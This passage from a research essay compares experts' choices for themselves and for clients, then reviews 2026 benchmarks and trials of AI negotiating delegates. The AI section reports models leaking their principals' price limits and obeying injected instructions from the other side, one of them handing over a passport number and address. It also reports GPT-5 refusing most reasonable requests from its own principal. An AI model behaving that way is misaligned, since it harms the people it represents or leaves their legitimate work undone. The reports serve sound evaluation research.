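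A researcher who saw only the second round would find advisers taking the same gamble they recommended, and would probably attribute this to their tastes. The bonus caused both choices, which can be seen only because the experiment had a control group. The Canadian study has no such group because all its advisers worked in a commission-based business. The after-career test doesn't solve this problem. It shows that advisers weren't choosing their own investments just for clients to see, but a belief they acquired because of commissions could easily persist after they left the job.

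Linnainmaa and colleagues have some evidence that advisers did not learn their habits at work. People who later became advisers were already buying expensive funds and recent winners before they had clients. But these people appear in the records because they had accounts at the firm, and some were ordinary clients. Those clients may have picked up the habits from their own advisers, who were working for commissions.

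The firms don't seem to have taught their advisers very different things. Client characteristics explained 8.1 percent of the variation in the fees clients paid. Adding the firm raised this to 8.3 percent, and adding the adviser raised it to 26.1 percent. But there were only two firms, so they could both have taught the same thing.

In the 2015 draft, differences in how much advisers earned per dollar of clients' money explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in how strongly clients chased returns. Adding the adviser's own return chasing, as a measure of belief, raised this to 11.2 percent. These figures reflect only differences between advisers, so they would miss the effect of commissions if commissions had pushed all advisers equally towards active funds.

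These explanations lead to different predictions about a ban on commissions. If advisers are knowingly selling bad funds, their advice should improve soon after a ban. If commissions have shaped their beliefs, it should improve slowly or not at all. *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) argues from an experiment that bias can persist. If the main problem is who enters the job, existing advisers should carry on as before, but those who join after the ban should hold cheaper funds in their own accounts. Comparing advisers who joined before and after the bans in Australia or the United Kingdom could test this.

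### Fund managers' own money

Employees of fund companies also seem to believe in their products. Dvorak and Norbu (2013), cited by Linnainmaa and colleagues, found that these employees put a disproportionate share of their retirement savings into their own company's expensive, actively managed funds. Dvorak (2015) found that consultants who design retirement plans for other companies offer their own staff similar plans. But where the plans differed, the funds found only in the clients' plans were more expensive, so conflicts of interest may explain some of that difference.

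Khorana, Servaes and Wedge (2007), in *Portfolio Manager Ownership and Fund Performance*, found that investors in American funds do better when the manager has his own money in the fund. For every extra 0.01 percent of a fund that its manager owned, its later risk-adjusted return was about 0.03 percentage points higher.

Ownership probably doesn't cause most of this difference. In a $500 million fund, an extra 0.01 percent stake is $50,000. If the fund's annual return rises by 0.03 percentage points, investors together gain $150,000 a year, but the manager gains only $15 on his extra stake. That is unlikely to make him work much harder, especially when his salary and bonus already give him stronger reasons to do well. More likely, managers invest more when they have reason to be confident in their fund. Khorana and colleagues also found larger stakes in funds with better past performance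 and in those with lower sales charges. A manager's stake may therefore be a useful signal to investors, but forcing reluctant managers to buy in would not necessarily improve returns. Studying managers whose employers began to require such investments would be a better test of cause.

Fund managers don't seem to be especially good at investing for themselves either. Bodnaruk and Simonov (2015), in *Do Financial Experts Make Better Investment Decisions?*, examined the private portfolios of fund managers in Sweden. The managers earned no more than comparable investors, diversified no better and showed the same biases. They did much better only with stocks their funds also held, which they presumably knew more about than other people did. Their private choices might therefore be a reasonable standard for what a well-informed investor would do with those stocks, but not for how a client should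 invest her savings.

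## Separating information, preference and incentive effects

Incentives, information, preferences, role and selection can all contribute to a self-client gap, which is a single number. To measure one of these effects, a researcher needs a comparison in which that effect changes and the other four stay the same. No study of experts' own choices includes such a comparison for all five.

### What has to change and what has to stay the same

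Isolating the incentive effect requires changing the agent's pay while the clients and their knowledge stay the same. Johnson and Rehavi came close by comparing similar mothers in hospitals that profited from caesareans and in HMO hospitals that lost money on them. But hospitals have incentives too, and may restrict what their doctors can do. Johnson and Rehavi acknowledge that their estimate may include the effects of both doctors' and hospitals' incentives.

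Another approach is to study changes in fees. Johnson and Rehavi cite Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999), who studied Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and found that the caesarean rate rose by 0.7 percentage points when the extra fee for the operation rose by $100. At that rate, removing the $369 difference in Medicare fees would cut the caesarean rate by about 2.6 points, which is close to the 2-point gap between doctors and other mothers outside the HMO. The two figures may be close by chance, since Medicaid patients are poorer than the mothers in the Californian sample.

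A fee cut also lowers the doctor's income, which separately affects treatment choices. Gruber and Owings (1996) found that obstetricians performed more caesareans when falling birth rates reduced their earnings. A 5 percent fall in income raised the caesarean rate by 1 percentage point. To isolate the effect of the financial incentive to operate, a study would have to hold the doctor's total income constant, for example by raising the fee for vaginal births as the fee for caesareans falls.

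To isolate the information effect, a study needs clients' knowledge to vary while the agent's pay stays the same. Levitt and Syverson compared streets where neighbours' sale prices were more or less informative, and Johnson and Rehavi compared patients who were themselves doctors, in specialties more or less related to childbirth. In both studies, other things may have varied with knowledge, such as the quality of the houses in the first and the obstetrician's loyalty to colleagues in the second.

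Preferences are harder to isolate because researchers can't give patients a doctor's tastes without the medical training. Instead, studies usually compare doctors with people of similar education and wealth, such as the lawyers in the Swiss survey of operations and in the Medicare death records. This accounts for tastes that come with money or schooling, but not for those that led doctors to choose medicine over law.

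Comparing one person's choices before and after a job change controls for her tastes better than comparing different people does. Linnainmaa and colleagues did this by tracking financial advisers who left the industry. But people who leave a job may also need different investments.

The role effect is the easiest to study by experiment. Ubel and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to choose a treatment for themselves or recommend one to a patient, but the doctors could still have assumed that patients' tastes differed from their own. A stricter experiment would first ask each doctor how bad she thinks a colostomy is, and then describe a patient who feels the same way.

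Selection effects disappear if agents choose for themselves and for clients in the same case, such as a hypothetical illness, or if treatments are assigned at random. Otherwise, researchers can adjust only for recorded differences.

### Patients who had read about antibiotics

In *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) varied patients' knowledge directly, in the Chinese experiment that Johnson describes in her review. They sent pairs of trained patients with identical flu-like complaints to the same doctor. One patient in each pair only described the symptoms, while the other added that, according to the internet, people with a simple cold or flu should not take antibiotics.

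The doctor's financial interests were the same in both visits. Patients who showed knowledge got fewer antibiotics and cheaper prescriptions, and doctors told them more about possible side effects.

Doctors may have taken the remark to mean that the patient didn't want antibiotics, so Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, also varied the doctors' financial interest. They trained 15 students and sent five to each of 60 hospitals in Beijing, for 300 visits in all. Every student reported two days of tiredness, a sore throat and a poor appetite, and a temperature of 37°C that morning. Under official guidelines, doctors should prescribe antibiotics only when symptoms and tests confirm a bacterial infection, so none of these patients should have got any.

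The doctors had a financial reason to prescribe antibiotics anyway. Hospitals could add 15 percent to the price of drugs and earned more than half their revenue from selling them, and doctors' bonuses often depended on that revenue. One student in each group therefore said she would buy the medicine at a drugstore where her sister-in-law worked, so the hospital would earn nothing from the prescription. Another made the remark about antibiotics, a third did both, and a fourth gave the doctor a pen worth 1.4 yuan (about 22 cents). The fifth only described the symptoms. Currie and colleagues assigned these roles at random.

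| What the patient did | Got a prescription for antibiotics | Average cost of the drugs prescribed (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Only described the symptoms | 63.3% | 104.7 |
| Offered a pen | 50.0% | 82.9 |
| Showed knowledge of antibiotics | 43.3% | 71.1 |
| Said she would buy the drugs elsewhere | 11.7% | 38.3 |
| Showed knowledge and would buy elsewhere | 8.3% | 30.6 |

A doctor who sincerely thought antibiotics would help should have prescribed them regardless of where the patient planned to buy them. Sincere belief can therefore explain only about 12 of the original 63 points. The sister-in-law complicates this slightly, because a doctor might have worried that someone at a drugstore would question a bad prescription.

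The pen was a test of whether doctors prescribed antibiotics to please patients who they thought wanted them. If so, doctors who were offered the gift should have prescribed more. They seem to have prescribed fewer, although the fall is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between the students.

In these results, the sizes of the knowledge and pay effects also depend on which is changed first. When patients showed knowledge, prescriptions fell by 20 points if the doctor could profit from them, but by only about 3 points if he could not. The total fall of 55 points can therefore be split into 20 for knowledge and 35 for pay, or 3 for knowledge and 52 for pay. With just 60 visits in each group, the difference between 20 and 3 could be chance (its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 37). The difference is in the expected direction, since a doctor with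 nothing to gain has little reason to exploit a patient's ignorance.

The 20 points probably understate the effect of real medical knowledge, because one sentence from the internet doesn't make a patient as well informed as a doctor. Removing the profit also meant that patients got less advice. When doctors prescribed drugs to patients who only described their symptoms, 32 percent explained how to take them, but none did so for patients who were going to buy elsewhere.

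The findings also suggest that changing the official rules on doctors' pay may not be enough. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* reports that the Chinese health ministry separated hospital doctors' pay from drug sales in 2010, but that this and later reforms were ineffective. The students visited doctors between October 2011 and January 2012, after the 2010 reform, and where they planned to buy their medicine still made a very large difference.

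Neither experiment measures a self-client gap, because no doctor in either one was treating herself. The researchers didn't need that comparison because the guidelines gave them a clear standard. Where no such standard exists, as with a slow labour, the main alternative is the care experts receive as patients, and researchers have to find some other way to remove the effect of tastes.

### An invented example with two payment systems

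Suppose some hospitals pay obstetricians a fee for each operation, while others pay them a salary and reward them for staying under budget. The table shows invented figures for caesareans per 100 births.

| | Fee | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients | 30 | 24 |
| Doctors as patients | 25 | 25 |
| Gap (doctors minus others) | −5 | +1 |

The difference between the gaps is 1 − (−5) = 6. To see what this 6 measures, suppose that informed patients with ordinary tastes would have 27 caesareans per 100 births in either kind of hospital. Fees lead obstetricians to perform 3 too many on other patients, and salaries lead them to perform 3 too few. Doctors know enough to avoid both problems. They dislike surgery, which lowers their rate by 3, but they are older than other mothers, which raises it by 1. They therefore have 27 − 3 + 1 = 25 caesareans in both places, and the gaps are

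gap under fees = (−3 + 1) − 3 = −5

gap under salaries = (−3 + 1) + 3 = +1

difference = 3 + 3 = 6

The preference effect (−3) and the selection effect (+1) cancel because they are the same in both gaps. Anything about a hospital that changes both groups' rates equally, such as a shortage of operating rooms, would also cancel. Neither gap includes a role effect, because an obstetrician is advising someone else in all four cells.

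The remaining 6 points are the total effect of pay on patients who can't judge the advice they get. As in Johnson and Rehavi's model, this is a joint effect of incentives and information. A researcher with data only from the fee hospitals would have reported 5 needless caesareans per 100 births, and one with data only from the salary hospitals would have reported 1 missing caesarean per 100. There were actually 3 needless caesareans per 100 births at the fee hospitals and 3 missing at the salary hospitals.

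If doctors' knowledge protects them only partly, the difference between the gaps is only a lower bound on the effect of pay. Suppose fees also cause 1 extra caesarean among doctors, and salaries cause 1 too few. Doctors' rates are then 26 and 24, the gaps are −4 and 0, and their difference is 4.

The cancelling works only if doctors' tastes are the same in both kinds of hospital. Suppose pay has no effect, but salary hospitals have more midwives, who help women avoid surgery. This lowers everyone's rate by 6 points, from 30 to 24 for other patients. Doctors who strongly dislike surgery choose the fee hospitals, where they have 5 fewer caesareans than other patients. Doctors who choose the salary hospitals are slightly keener on surgery than other patients and have 1 more. Doctors' rates are then 25 in both places, as in the table, but the 6-point difference comes entirely from taste.

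Johnson and Rehavi argue that tastes could explain their results only if the difference between doctors' and other mothers' tastes reversed between fee and salary hospitals. This is true if tastes have to explain the whole result, but a smaller shift in that difference would still distort the estimate. If dislike of surgery lowered doctors' rate by 4 points in the fee hospitals and 2 in the salary hospitals, tastes would account for 2 of the estimated 6 points without any reversal.

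The recorded differences between doctors and other mothers were not quite the same inside the HMO's hospitals as outside them. Before any adjustment, 27.4 percent of doctors and 29.1 percent of other mothers had a caesarean outside the HMO's hospitals, compared with 31.0 and 26.1 percent inside them. The gap between doctors and other mothers was therefore −1.7 percentage points outside and +4.9 inside, a difference of 6.6 points. Adjusting for age, medical risks and other recorded characteristics reduces this to about 5.5. Comparing the two gaps therefore did not fully cancel the effect of recorded differences, which left about a point, and it may not have cancelled the effect of unrecorded ones either.

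The size of the smallest group limits how precise the answer can be. If the salary hospitals had 500 doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval for their rate would be about 3.8 points either way, too wide to distinguish a gap of +1 point from zero. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 7,200 doctors.

### Turning a gap into a loss

A gap in prices, days or operations is not yet a loss. To convert it, a researcher has to work out how much better off the client would have been with the expert's choice, judged by the client's own values. For a house sale, this means

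loss = extra price the seller would keep − cost of waiting − cost of risk

On the $300,000 house, Levitt and Syverson's premium of 3.7 percent implies a loss of about $8,900 after commission and waiting, and a premium of 1.6 percent implies about $3,000. Neither figure accounts for the seller's dislike of risk. Suppose she would take $4,000 less on average to avoid the uncertainty of turning down an offer. Her loss is then $4,900 with the larger premium, but with the smaller one she is $1,000 better off for accepting early, and her agent's advice was good. Sale records don't show how much a seller dislikes risk, so the usual figures leave it out and are upper bounds on the loss for risk-averse sellers.

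Prices can also give an upper bound on buyers' losses when the choice is between two products. NBER's *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014) puts the price of a store-brand product at about a third of the national brand's. At CVS, a bottle of national-brand aspirin cost $4.30 more than the store brand. Suppose 15 of every 100 buyers choose the national brand but would switch if they knew what a pharmacist knows. Since they would switch, the national brand must be worth less than $4.30 extra to each of them. If it is also no worse than the store brand, each of them loses between nothing and $4.30, and all 15 together lose at most $64.50.

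The gap in purchases doesn't show where in that range the true figure lies. To get a single estimate, Bronnenberg and colleagues had to add a model of demand and pricing.

The loss from needless caesareans also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Johnson and Rehavi calculate that hospital and doctors' charges in the United States would fall by nearly $2 billion a year if obstetricians treated all mothers as they treat mothers who are doctors. Obstetricians earn only about $30 million in fees from the needless operations. But insurers rarely pay the full charges, which are much higher than costs. A caesarean adds about $6,000 to a hospital's charges but only $1,000 to $3,000 to its costs. If the same ratio holds for the whole $2 billion, the real saving would be about $0.3 billion to $1 billion, plus whatever mothers would pay to avoid surgery.

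Even doctors may have more caesareans than is best for society, since they are insured and don't pay the full cost. Johnson and Rehavi are unsure whether the low caesarean rate in the HMO's hospitals is a loss at all. About 5 in every 100 mothers avoided an operation, which saves roughly $300 in charges per mother. Treating the additional complications costs $25 per mother, or $155 ignoring the complications that became rarer. The HMO clearly saves money, but these figures leave out pain and recovery time, which could make the mothers better or worse off.

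For end-of-life care, we can't establish even a bound. Some patients may greatly value another week in intensive care while others find it a torment, so a gap in days could be a loss or a gain. The gap between financial advisers and their clients doesn't give a bound either, because it leaves out every mistake they share.

### False alarms and false comfort

A gap in the experts' favour is not evidence of agency costs if it comes only from preference or selection effects. An adviser's savings may grow faster than a cautious client's because he holds more stocks, and an estate agent's house may sell for more because it has a better kitchen. One check is whether the gap remains when experts are compared with clients who have similar tastes and cases. A gap can also arise without agency costs when an agent's restraint serves other people, as when a doctor prescribes narrow-spectrum antibiotics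 to limit resistance.

Clients can be harmed even when the gap is zero. Experts may suffer the same harm, as advisers do when they buy expensive funds, or two effects may cancel. In the invented example, if doctors were the same age as other mothers and liked surgery enough to have 3 more caesareans per 100 births, the gap in the fee hospitals would be zero, even though other patients still had 3 needless operations per 100 births. An outside standard, such as a market index or a medical guideline, can reveal a loss that the gap does not show. A second payment system can also reveal effects that cancel under the first.

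The table below shows how far the evidence separates the effects in each case. "Ruled out" means the effect could contribute little or nothing to the result. "Bounded" means the evidence limits its size, though sometimes only loosely. "Left open" means it could be large. For the births, information is left open because obstetricians may take more care with colleagues. In the surveys, incentives are only bounded, because doctors who earned no fees may still have carried over a fear of lawsuits from their practices. The Beijing entries refer to differences between the students' visits, since there is no self-client gap.

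| Case | Incentive | Information | Preference | Role | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents' own houses | Bounded | Ruled out on its own | Left open | Left open | Bounded |
| Births to doctors | Bounded | Left open | Bounded | Ruled out | Bounded |
| Antibiotics in Beijing | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Prescriptions for Swedish doctors and their families | Left open | Bounded | Left open | Left open | Bounded |
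| Doctors' last months of life | Left open | Left open | Left open | Ruled out | Left open |
| Surveys of doctors choosing or advising | Bounded | Ruled out | Left open | Left open | Ruled out |
| Experiments with small sums of money | Ruled out | Ruled out | Left open | Bounded | Ruled out |
| Pharmacists buying headache tablets | Ruled out | Bounded | Bounded | Ruled out | Bounded |
| Danish doctors prescribing for themselves | Ruled out | Ruled out | Left open | Left open | Bounded |
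| Financial advisers' own funds | Left open | Ruled out on its own | Left open | Left open | Left open |

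## How AI delegates are tested now

Researchers can compare how estate agents sell their own houses with how they sell clients' houses, or the treatment doctors choose for themselves with the treatment they choose for patients. An AI system has no house or body of its own, so researchers use other standards to test AI delegates, which are AI systems authorised to negotiate, buy or sell for someone. They check whether the delegate broke a rule, or they compare its deals with the best ones available, another model's deals, or what the principal wanted.

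A delegate may do badly because it is serving some other interest (disloyalty) or because it is bad at the job (incompetence). The principal loses the same amount either way. A better model would fix incompetence, but disloyalty may require changing who profits from the delegate's choices.

### What AI delegates do

Several companies already offer AI delegates. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions voice agents that book restaurants and Google's "Ask for Me", which phones small businesses to ask about prices and availability. Pine AI, where Li works, has a service that negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone.

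Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further and let AI delegates close deals without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the trial, held among its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun.

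The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods. One employee acquired a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Of those asked afterwards, 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

### Breaches of duty

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns five legal duties of human agents into a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Loyalty means never agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit. Obedience means asking before going beyond the authority the principal has given, and confidentiality means keeping the principal's secrets. The other two duties are candour and diligence.

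In one scenario, an agent asks an internet company for a credit on a customer's bill. The customer will not accept less than $145. Her instructions let the agent accept any offer above a higher figure, say $170, without asking her, but it needs her approval for anything in between. The agent has at most ten turns to make offers, send documents, consult her, or escalate the complaint.

A delegate achieves "faithful success" if it does not breach loyalty, obedience or confidentiality and either reaches an agreement within the limit or walks away when no such agreement is possible. Liu wrote 252 situations and combined each with seven tactics the other side might use, such as a very low first offer or false urgency, for a total of 1,764 scenarios.

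A fixed program decides what the other side offers. After each rejection or counteroffer, it raises its offer by a fixed fraction of the gap between that offer and the most it will pay. With a hypothetical maximum of $200 and a fraction of one quarter, an opening offer of $140 rises to $155 and then to about $166. The program will pay more if the agent sends the right evidence, such as a receipt. But if the agent reveals the customer's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and never raises it.

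Because the program follows the same rules whichever model it faces, a good result can't come from a weak opponent. It also allowed Liu to measure what revealing the limit costs. Each agreement gets the score

(v − r) / (v\* − r)

where v is the value of the deal, r is the principal's limit, and v\* is the best value that a faithful agent could have reached. If v\* were $205 for the internet bill, a credit of $187 would score 0.70 and a credit of $145 would score zero.

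Liu first tested a simple rule-based agent that asks before accepting and never reveals secrets. It scored 0.70 on average. Adding only one sentence that stated the limit reduced the score to zero. On the internet bill, that sentence would cost the customer $42.

The language models lost less by revealing the limit because they had less to lose. Liu added the sentence revealing it to two models' first messages. Among negotiations that ended in agreement both with and without the sentence, and in which the model had not revealed the limit on its own, the score fell by 0.30 to 0.32, or about $18 to $19 on the same bill. Even this loss is a worst case, since AI systems on the other side of a negotiation often fail to exploit a limit they know.

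The table shows results for the rule-based agent and four of the 17 language models, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The average score covers only scenarios where an acceptable agreement was possible.

| Agent | Faithful success | Reached an agreement | Average score | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based agent | 92% | 82% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 0.32 | 2% |
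| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 0.16 | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 0.12 | 18% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | −0.01 | 80% |

The first model in the table had the highest rate of faithful success, and the last tied for the lowest. Across all 17 models, 48 percent of agreements involved at least one breach. Most models were much better at respecting the limit than at keeping it secret. Even the best model told the internet company that the customer would complain to the regulator unless she got "at or above $145", and she got exactly $145.

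### Why the models breach their duties

A breach alone does not show whether the agent was self-interested or incompetent. An estate agent who tells a buyer the seller's lowest price may want a quick commission or may have spoken carelessly. In Liu's scenarios, the models had nothing to gain from a breach, so incompetence is the more natural explanation for most breaches. The models that reached few agreements also tended to have few faithful successes.

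The models were also vulnerable to prompt injection, one of the seven tactics, in which the other side hides an instruction to the agent in its message. When told that an "automated compliance check" needed the customer's passport number and home address, Gemma-4-12B supplied both. The models followed such instructions in 5 to 57 percent of the cases where they received them. Prompt injection reduced faithful success by 12 percentage points, compared with 9 for stonewalling and 7 for a very low opening offer.

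The models do not seem to fail mainly because they don't know their duties. Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a checklist of these duties, and its rate of faithful success did not change significantly. But Liu ran most of the models with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low, and tested none of the leading proprietary models, so delegates now on sale may do better.

Faithful success also doesn't measure whether an agent settles too early, the fault that Levitt and Syverson suspected in estate agents. Suppose the internet company would have paid $200, but the agent recommends $150 and the customer approves. If the agent has revealed no secrets, this counts as a faithful success, although the customer has lost $50. Agents with fairly similar success rates can therefore have very different average scores. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had a success rate of 75 percent and the rule-based agent 92 percent,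 but Gemma's average score was less than half the rule-based agent's. The benchmark reports diligence separately, mainly by checking whether the agent takes a complaint further when an institution stonewalls.

### Loyalty to whoever is speaking

Chat models learn to help the person they are talking to, who in a negotiation is usually on the other side. Li and Shi think this habit is the root cause of many failures, as when an agent selling a car tells a buyer who asks the lowest price the seller would take. Such an agent is helping the wrong person. This is hard to classify as either disloyalty or incompetence, because the agent is not pursuing its own interests and is able to keep a secret.

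The PrincipalBench test has 75 items and also checks for the opposite fault, refusing reasonable requests from the agent's own principal. Of 13 models, nine did harm in less than 20 percent of trials, one in 20 to 50 percent, and three in more than half. Those three rarely leaked anything and mostly failed by refusing requests, such as one to summarise the principal's own notes.

One of the three was GPT-5, which failed 93 percent of trials on a set of new items. It was among the most capable models of its time, so it probably did not fail for lack of ability. Its refusals look more like misplaced caution, similar to that of the doctors who seemed to fear lawsuits even when answering a questionnaire.

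PrincipalBench uses other language models to judge whether the agent did harm. In a check, three of these judges agreed on all 60 conversations, but Li and Shi had chosen conversations where the answer was clear.

Telling a model to keep secrets can also make it less useful. When Liu added Li and Shi's loyalty rules to Qwen3.5-9B's instructions, the model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement dropped from 59 to 26 percent, and faithful success fell by 7 points.

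Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, measure leaks by what an opponent could work out from the agent's reply. They give each secret i a weight w of 1, 2 or 3 for its importance, and a score s from 0 to 1 for how far the reply gives it away. The leakage is

L = (sum of w·s) / (sum of w)

Suppose a tenant's agent reveals her maximum rent (w = 3, s = 1), hints at her moving date (w = 2, s = 0.33), and conceals that she has no alternative flat (w = 1, s = 0). The leakage is then 3.66 / 6, or 61 percent.

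The test has 10,298 samples, some of which check whether false information changes the agent's decisions. Even GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget while negotiating a rental. It also changed its financial recommendations in response to fake endorsements, although it had information on how much cash the user needed to keep available.

Huang and colleagues then trained small models against an opponent that tried to work out their secrets, and their leakage in single replies fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. The models also improved at the tasks themselves, by up to 11 points. Training can therefore reduce leaks, but these results don't establish why. The models may have learned how to keep a secret, or the training may have weakened their habit of helping whoever is speaking.

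### The best possible deal

Bargaining theory offers another standard, the deal that two skilled negotiators should reach. Suppose a factory can make a part for $60 and a shop can earn $100 from it. In a standard model by John Nash, two equally strong sides agree on the price p that maximises

(p − 60)(100 − p)

This is $80, which gives each side $20. A buying agent that pays $86 has therefore cost the shop $6.

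The theoretical price is a good standard only if the other side bargains as the theory assumes. If this factory was desperate and would have accepted $65, even an agent that paid $80 did badly. Liu's v\* avoids this problem because he wrote the program on the other side and knows what it would have accepted. In a real negotiation, nobody outside the factory knows the lowest price it would accept.

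A shortfall from the best deal measures the principal's loss but not its cause. An agent that secretly favours the factory could pay the same $86 as one that bargains badly. Knowing what the agent believed would help to tell them apart. TERMS-Bench, another 2026 benchmark described by Liu, scores both the deals that agents get and the accuracy of their beliefs. If an agent correctly judges that the factory would accept $65 and still pays $86, it did not lack information, but it may have lacked the skill to use it. Accurate beliefs therefore don't prove disloyalty. The agents in TERMS-Bench also negotiate for themselves, so the benchmark does not test loyalty to a principal.

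### A stronger model as the standard

Anthropic secretly ran its office market four times at once, and only one run determined who got which goods. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

This design avoids most of the difficulties in comparing estate agents' own houses with their clients' houses. The owner, the item and the interview stayed the same from run to run, and the model that bargained was chosen at random. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

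On average across the 782 deals in all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so these differences are roughly 12 to 13 percent. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. The price differences cover only items that sold, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

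The employees mostly didn't notice the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Anthropic showed them what they had bought and sold in each run, without saying which model had acted for them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

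That vote is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share who prefer Opus runs from about 41 to 78 percent, so a clear majority might prefer it in a larger trial. Still, more than a third of these people failed to see the disadvantage with both results in front of them, so it would be very hard to spot in ordinary life, where they would see only one.

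Neither model had anything to gain from a bad deal, so the gap is good evidence of a difference in skill. If a shop supplied the weaker delegate, the same gap could reflect disloyalty. Comparing two models also doesn't reveal mistakes they share, just as comparing financial advisers with their clients didn't. For example, an agent of either kind might have bought the second snowboard if the interview hadn't mentioned the first.

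### What the principal wanted

Anthropic tried to measure this kind of misunderstanding in a second trial, in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. *Project Swap* (2026) reports that each employee talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and also ranked ten books. Agents then traded for them. Anthropic had the agents rank the same ten books to check how well they understood their principals.

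The agent and its principal agreed on which of two books was better for 61 percent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, though Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short chat. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent got about 27 right instead of the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about people, not because they traded badly. These employees lost out because their agents didn't know enough about their tastes, which is the reverse of the usual problem, where clients know too little about their agents.

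Comparing the agent's ranking with the principal's own therefore helps show why a delegate failed. If the agent trades well according to its own ranking, but that ranking is wrong, it has misunderstood its principal. If its ranking is right and it still ends up with a book she dislikes, it has traded badly, which could be due to disloyalty or lack of skill. However, an agent that wanted to favour someone else could also pretend to misunderstand.

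Comparing an agent's bargaining with how its principal would have bargained is more awkward, because people differ in how well they negotiate and a delegate may reproduce those differences. Anthropic cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's demographic characteristics and how they instruct their agents affect how well the agents do.

Project Deal found little sign of this. Employees who asked for hard bargaining sold their goods for about $6 more, but mainly because they had also named higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect, and buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. With only 69 people, though, the trial could have missed a modest effect. In *Project Swap*, Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

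Even if delegates behaved just like their principals, they would not always serve them well. Suppose a shy seller would let a $100 bicycle go for $70 to avoid an argument. An agent that also accepts $70 matches her behavior but loses her $30, unless she really would rather be thought generous. One employee in Project Deal asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle, because the buyers were his colleagues. For him, a lower price was partly a preference effect, and an agent that pushed for the highest price would have served him badly.

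### Shopping agents

An agent can choose for poor reasons even when it only has to pick among products, with no secrets to protect and possibly no need to bargain. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built in 2025, buying agents tended to take the first offer they received. In ACES, another 2025 test, a product's position on the page affected whether agents bought it. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the size of these biases may have changed.

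An agent that always accepts the first offer can overpay. Suppose five shops offer the same kettle for $20, $22, $24, $26 and $28, and their offers arrive in random order. The agent pays $24 on average, $4 more than it needs to. Researchers can detect this bias by shuffling the offers and changing nothing else, since a good agent would buy the $20 kettle in any order.

When the order is random, the mistake favours no particular shop, so it is a sign of incompetence. But the operator, the company that deploys the delegate, could make money from the same weakness by selling the first place to the shop with the $28 kettle. The agent would behave the same way, but the customer's $8 loss would now serve the operator's interest. Shuffling the offers would still reveal the bias, but only a test that varies who benefits could show whether the agent favours its operator.

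## What counts as an AI system's own account

A researcher can vary who benefits from an agent's choice only if someone other than the customer could gain from it. An AI model has no use for a product such as a cheap kettle, so the researcher has to decide what would count as the model choosing on its own account.

The own-account condition is the part of a test in which the agent's own side gains. Researchers can tell the model that it will receive the gains itself. They can also look at gains to the company that made the model, for instance when the model recommends that company's products. Or the gains could go to the operator, which actually earns money when its agent sells a sponsored flight.

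### Gambles for tokens

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gave nine models choices between a sure number of abstract tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, with two equally likely outcomes. The researchers varied the sure number to find where each model switched from the gamble to the sure tokens. This point, called the certainty equivalent, is lower for a more cautious chooser. A model that always takes the option with the higher average scores about 9.5, because it turns down 9 sure tokens and accepts 10.

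The models chose for themselves, for a human, or for another AI system. The table shows their certainty equivalents in tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
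| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

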